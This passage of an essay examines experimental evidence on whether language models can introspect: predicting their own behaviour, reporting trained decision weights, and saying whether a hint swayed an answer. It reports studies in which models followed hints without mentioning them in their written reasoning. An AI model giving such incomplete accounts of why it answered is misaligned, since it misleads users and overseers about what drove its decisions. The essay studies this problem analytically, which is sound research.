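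This is good evidence that these models lacked privileged access to what they knew about grammar. It is weaker evidence against Binder and colleagues, because Song and colleagues didn't train their models to report on themselves, and Binder's models also did badly before that training. To settle the matter, someone would have to train a twin on the first model's behaviour and see whether it predicted that behaviour as well as the first model did.

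Even a tie between a model and its twin would be hard to interpret. The twin might predict the first model's behavior by working out what it would do itself and assuming the first model would do the same, as simulation theorists think people do with each other. In that case, both models might have a kind of access that a less similar outsider lacks.

### Reporting habits and preferences that training instilled

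In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues tested whether models can report their habits as well as single answers. They fine-tuned models on examples of a habit, such as making risky choices or writing insecure code, but the examples never described it. When asked about themselves, the models reported the habit, though nothing in the conversation revealed it. According to *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, later work found that a pattern of activity specific to the habit can account for this ability.

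Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest an explanation that doesn't involve self-access. The text the models first trained on may already link insecure code to descriptions of it as dangerous, so learning to produce the code could also make the descriptions more likely.

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by making the preferences random. The researchers invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, was choosing between flats. Each option had five features, and each feature had a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without stating the weights. They then used the models' new choices to estimate how heavily the models weighted each feature, and asked the models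 in separate conversations to report those weights.

GPT-4o's reported weights correlated at 0.54 with the weights it used. For the original GPT-4o, which hadn't learned the preferences, the correlation was only 0.10, so common sense explains very little of the accuracy. The researchers then trained the model on correct reports for half the characters and tested it on the other half. The correlation rose to 0.74, not far below what Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes. The smaller model's results were similar.

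A reliabilist needs a share of true reports, and a correlation isn't one. Reports of the exact weight will nearly always be slightly wrong. But we can estimate how often a report gets the direction right, for example that noise counts against a flat. If the used and reported weights both follow bell curves centred on zero and have correlation *r*, the share with the right direction is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

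with the angle in radians. This gives about 53% for a correlation of 0.10, 68% for 0.54 and 77% for 0.74. The real weights didn't follow a bell curve, so these figures are rough. They suggest that the trained model was a fairly good source on whether a feature counts for or against an option, and a poor one on exactly how much.

Plunkett and colleagues say they didn't test whether the models were introspecting. Training a model on Macbeth's choices might, as a side effect, have trained it to describe Macbeth's preferences correctly. The choices and the reports would then have a common cause, but the reports wouldn't depend on how the model chooses. The reports would be accurate until something changed only the choices or only the reports.

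### Looking for a shared source

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked inside models for a difference between reports that are only accurate and reports that are also grounded in the process they describe. They repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect, and trained them only on choices.

The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to choose as intended long before it could accurately report how it was choosing. At an early stage, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights it was using. At a later stage, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83. So if accurate reporting is a side effect of learning the choices, it develops later than the choices do.

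They switched off parts of the training layer by layer and found that the later version relied on information about the preferences five or six layers earlier in the network. They suspect that the components that put things into words can use this information only if it is available early enough. An experiment on a smaller model with 40 layers supports this explanation, because its reports became much more accurate when training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when it could change all of them.

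Atkinson and colleagues then trained 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter that made similar choices. For each model, they measured how far the same newly trained parts influenced both its choices and its reports, on a scale where 1 means the two patterns of influence match completely. The average was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. The two groups overlapped, so researchers can't yet use the measure to certify an individual model. They point out that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gets the right answer by a process that doesn't involve its decisions.

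Even if a model's choices and reports share a source, the model may not be observing its decisions as they happen. It may use the same stored preference to choose and to report, much as people may report their preferences from memory. That seems good enough for a report about a lasting preference, but it may not be for a report about what influenced one particular answer.

### Reasons that leave out what mattered

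A model can give true reasons for its answer but omit the one that decided it. A user who assumes the reasons are complete then has a false belief about why the model gave that answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues tested for such omissions in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. Models often followed the hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, asked Qwen3-8B how its answer would change without the hint. They built the test so that removing the hint would change roughly half the answers. In the paper's 2026 version, the untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. It correctly predicted its answer 96.4% of the time when the hint made no difference, but only 10.3% of the time when the hint did. A model that nearly always denies being influenced will be right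 whenever nothing has influenced it, so its denials are weak evidence.

Li and colleagues then trained the model on correct answers to such questions. They also trained it to say what would happen to its output if someone replaced part of its internal activity, and what sort of text activates a given internal pattern. They used a Llama model for the last task. The table compares models trained to describe themselves with models trained to describe another model.

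| What the model had to describe | Trained on itself | Close relative trained on it | Different model trained on it | Itself, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing a hint (exactly right) | 83.4% | Not tested | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Effect of replacing internal activity (exactly right) | 64.0% | Not tested | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Meaning of an internal pattern (score out of 100) | 76.2 | 77.0 | 70.3 | 40.1 |

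Training therefore made a large difference, and models usually learned to describe themselves better than a different model could. But the last row supports the objection about twins, because an earlier version of Llama described the patterns as well as the model they came from. A much larger Llama model did worse, scoring 63.9. When the researchers first helped it translate between its own patterns and the smaller model's, it reached 74.1, still slightly below the smaller model's score for describing itself. Similarity seems to matter more here than identity or general ability. In the hint test, too, a trained Qwen could have worked out its answer with and without the hint, and a close relative might have done the same.

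Asking a model about the hint also differs from asking it to explain its answer. Plunkett and colleagues distinguish what models can report when asked about a specific influence from what they mention unprompted. The training shows that a model that omits the hint needn't lack information about it. But a model might learn to answer "Would you have chosen B without the hint?" correctly and still leave the hint out whenever someone asks, "Why B?"

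*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) still leaves open whether language models have privileged access, and suggests testing this further by training one model to predict another's answers.

### When the task, the wording or the model changes

Binder and colleagues tested their models on new sets of prompts but asked about the same properties as in training. The models failed when they had to predict a property of a long answer. When asked about the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story, they did no better than if they had always guessed the most common answer. This fits the idea that they simulate themselves, since they could hardly simulate a whole story before answering. The training also didn't consistently improve their results on other tests of self-knowledge, except on a task similar to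 those in training.

Plunkett and colleagues found more transfer. They asked about 100 new characters, each making a new kind of choice for which the models had learned no preferences. Training in reporting raised GPT-4o's correlation from 0.46 to 0.71. Common sense could explain both the choices and the reports, though. If GPT-4o chooses breakfast cereal for Jean Valjean by considering what such a man would like, it can report his preferences in the same way, and so could another model. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that this is why most of their models reported ordinary preferences better than chance before any training. GPT-4o may have improved because it learned to look inward, or only because it learned to express its common-sense guesses as weights.

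Accuracy can also depend on whether a model reasons before it reports. Atkinson and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model stayed fairly accurate when it reasoned first, even at the stage when its immediate answers were poor. This result comes from a single training run, and they don't explain it. Perhaps the model worked through imaginary choices and inferred its preferences from them. If so, its more reliable reports came from a process that looks less like introspection than answering immediately does.

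The preferences in these experiments belong to characters, so the results are evidence about role-play. At the early stage, the accuracy of the same model's reports varied considerably between characters, which the average of 0.25 does not show. But all the characters made the same sort of choice between listed options. A model that reports Macbeth's preferences accurately might not describe its usual preferences accurately after a user has told it to be rude or reckless.

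Further training can also make a report out of date. Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This also changed its behaviour on other prompts. Where its behaviour had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The predictions had partly followed the change, although nobody had trained the model to predict its new answers.

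In the Qwen3 models, reports followed changes in behaviour less well. Training on random preferences first made the 32-billion-parameter model's reports less accurate. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to choose well, but their reports tended to get the direction of their preferences wrong. In the Gemma 4 models, reports either improved along with the choices or stayed poor. A developer therefore can't assume that a good score for reporting will hold after further training.

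Li and colleagues trained a model to describe a fixed copy of its original self, but the training changed the model, so a correct report about the copy may be wrong about the model that produces it. They recommend checking such reports against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

### A model asked about a new kind of decision

Suppose a company trains a model to report its decision weights. In tests where it chooses between flats, fridges or holidays, it correctly reports whether a feature counts for or against an option 77% of the time. The company then uses it to choose between job applicants. A manager asks the model whether gaps in employment count against an applicant. It correctly answers that they do, and she believes it.

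Someone who requires the whole mechanism to be reliable will ask whether the same mechanism produces the reports about flats and the reports about applicants. If it does, Lyons would probably treat the difference between them as only a difference in content, and the figure of 77 is at least relevant. If the model uses stored preferences to report on flats but common sense to report on applicants, the earlier tests measured a different process from the one that produces the reports about applicants.

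On the view that only relevant contexts count, whether the model's report is knowledge largely depends on how the company presents the applicants. If it describes each applicant with five numbers, the choice is quite similar to one between two flats described the same way. Choosing between two long letters of application is much less similar, and none of these experiments shows that the model's reports would still be accurate there.

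The company's plans matter more if knowledge requires ruling out errors that could easily have happened. Suppose the company retrains the model every month and nobody checks whether its reports still match its choices. The manager could then easily have received the same answer when it was false, so she doesn't know that gaps count against an applicant, even if this month's reports are very accurate.

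How a model arrives at its report matters most when the person asking fears that the model has an odd preference. Suppose the model's preferences are what anyone would expect in 90 kinds of decision out of 100. A model that reports whatever people would expect is right about those 90 and wrong about the other 10. A model with self-access that is right 75% of the time in every kind of decision scores lower overall, but it correctly reports about seven or eight of the 10 odd preferences, while the first model reports none of them correctly. A reliabilist could say that only the odd cases are relevant to this worry, but the person asking can't tell in advance which cases are odd.

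She can avoid relying on the report by testing the model's choices directly. She can have it choose between applicants in a few dozen invented pairs that differ in employment gaps and other features, then estimate the weight from its choices, as Plunkett and colleagues did. This works for decisions that are easy to repeat and to describe by a few features. When decisions are rare or depend on long documents, she needs the report more but is less able to check it.
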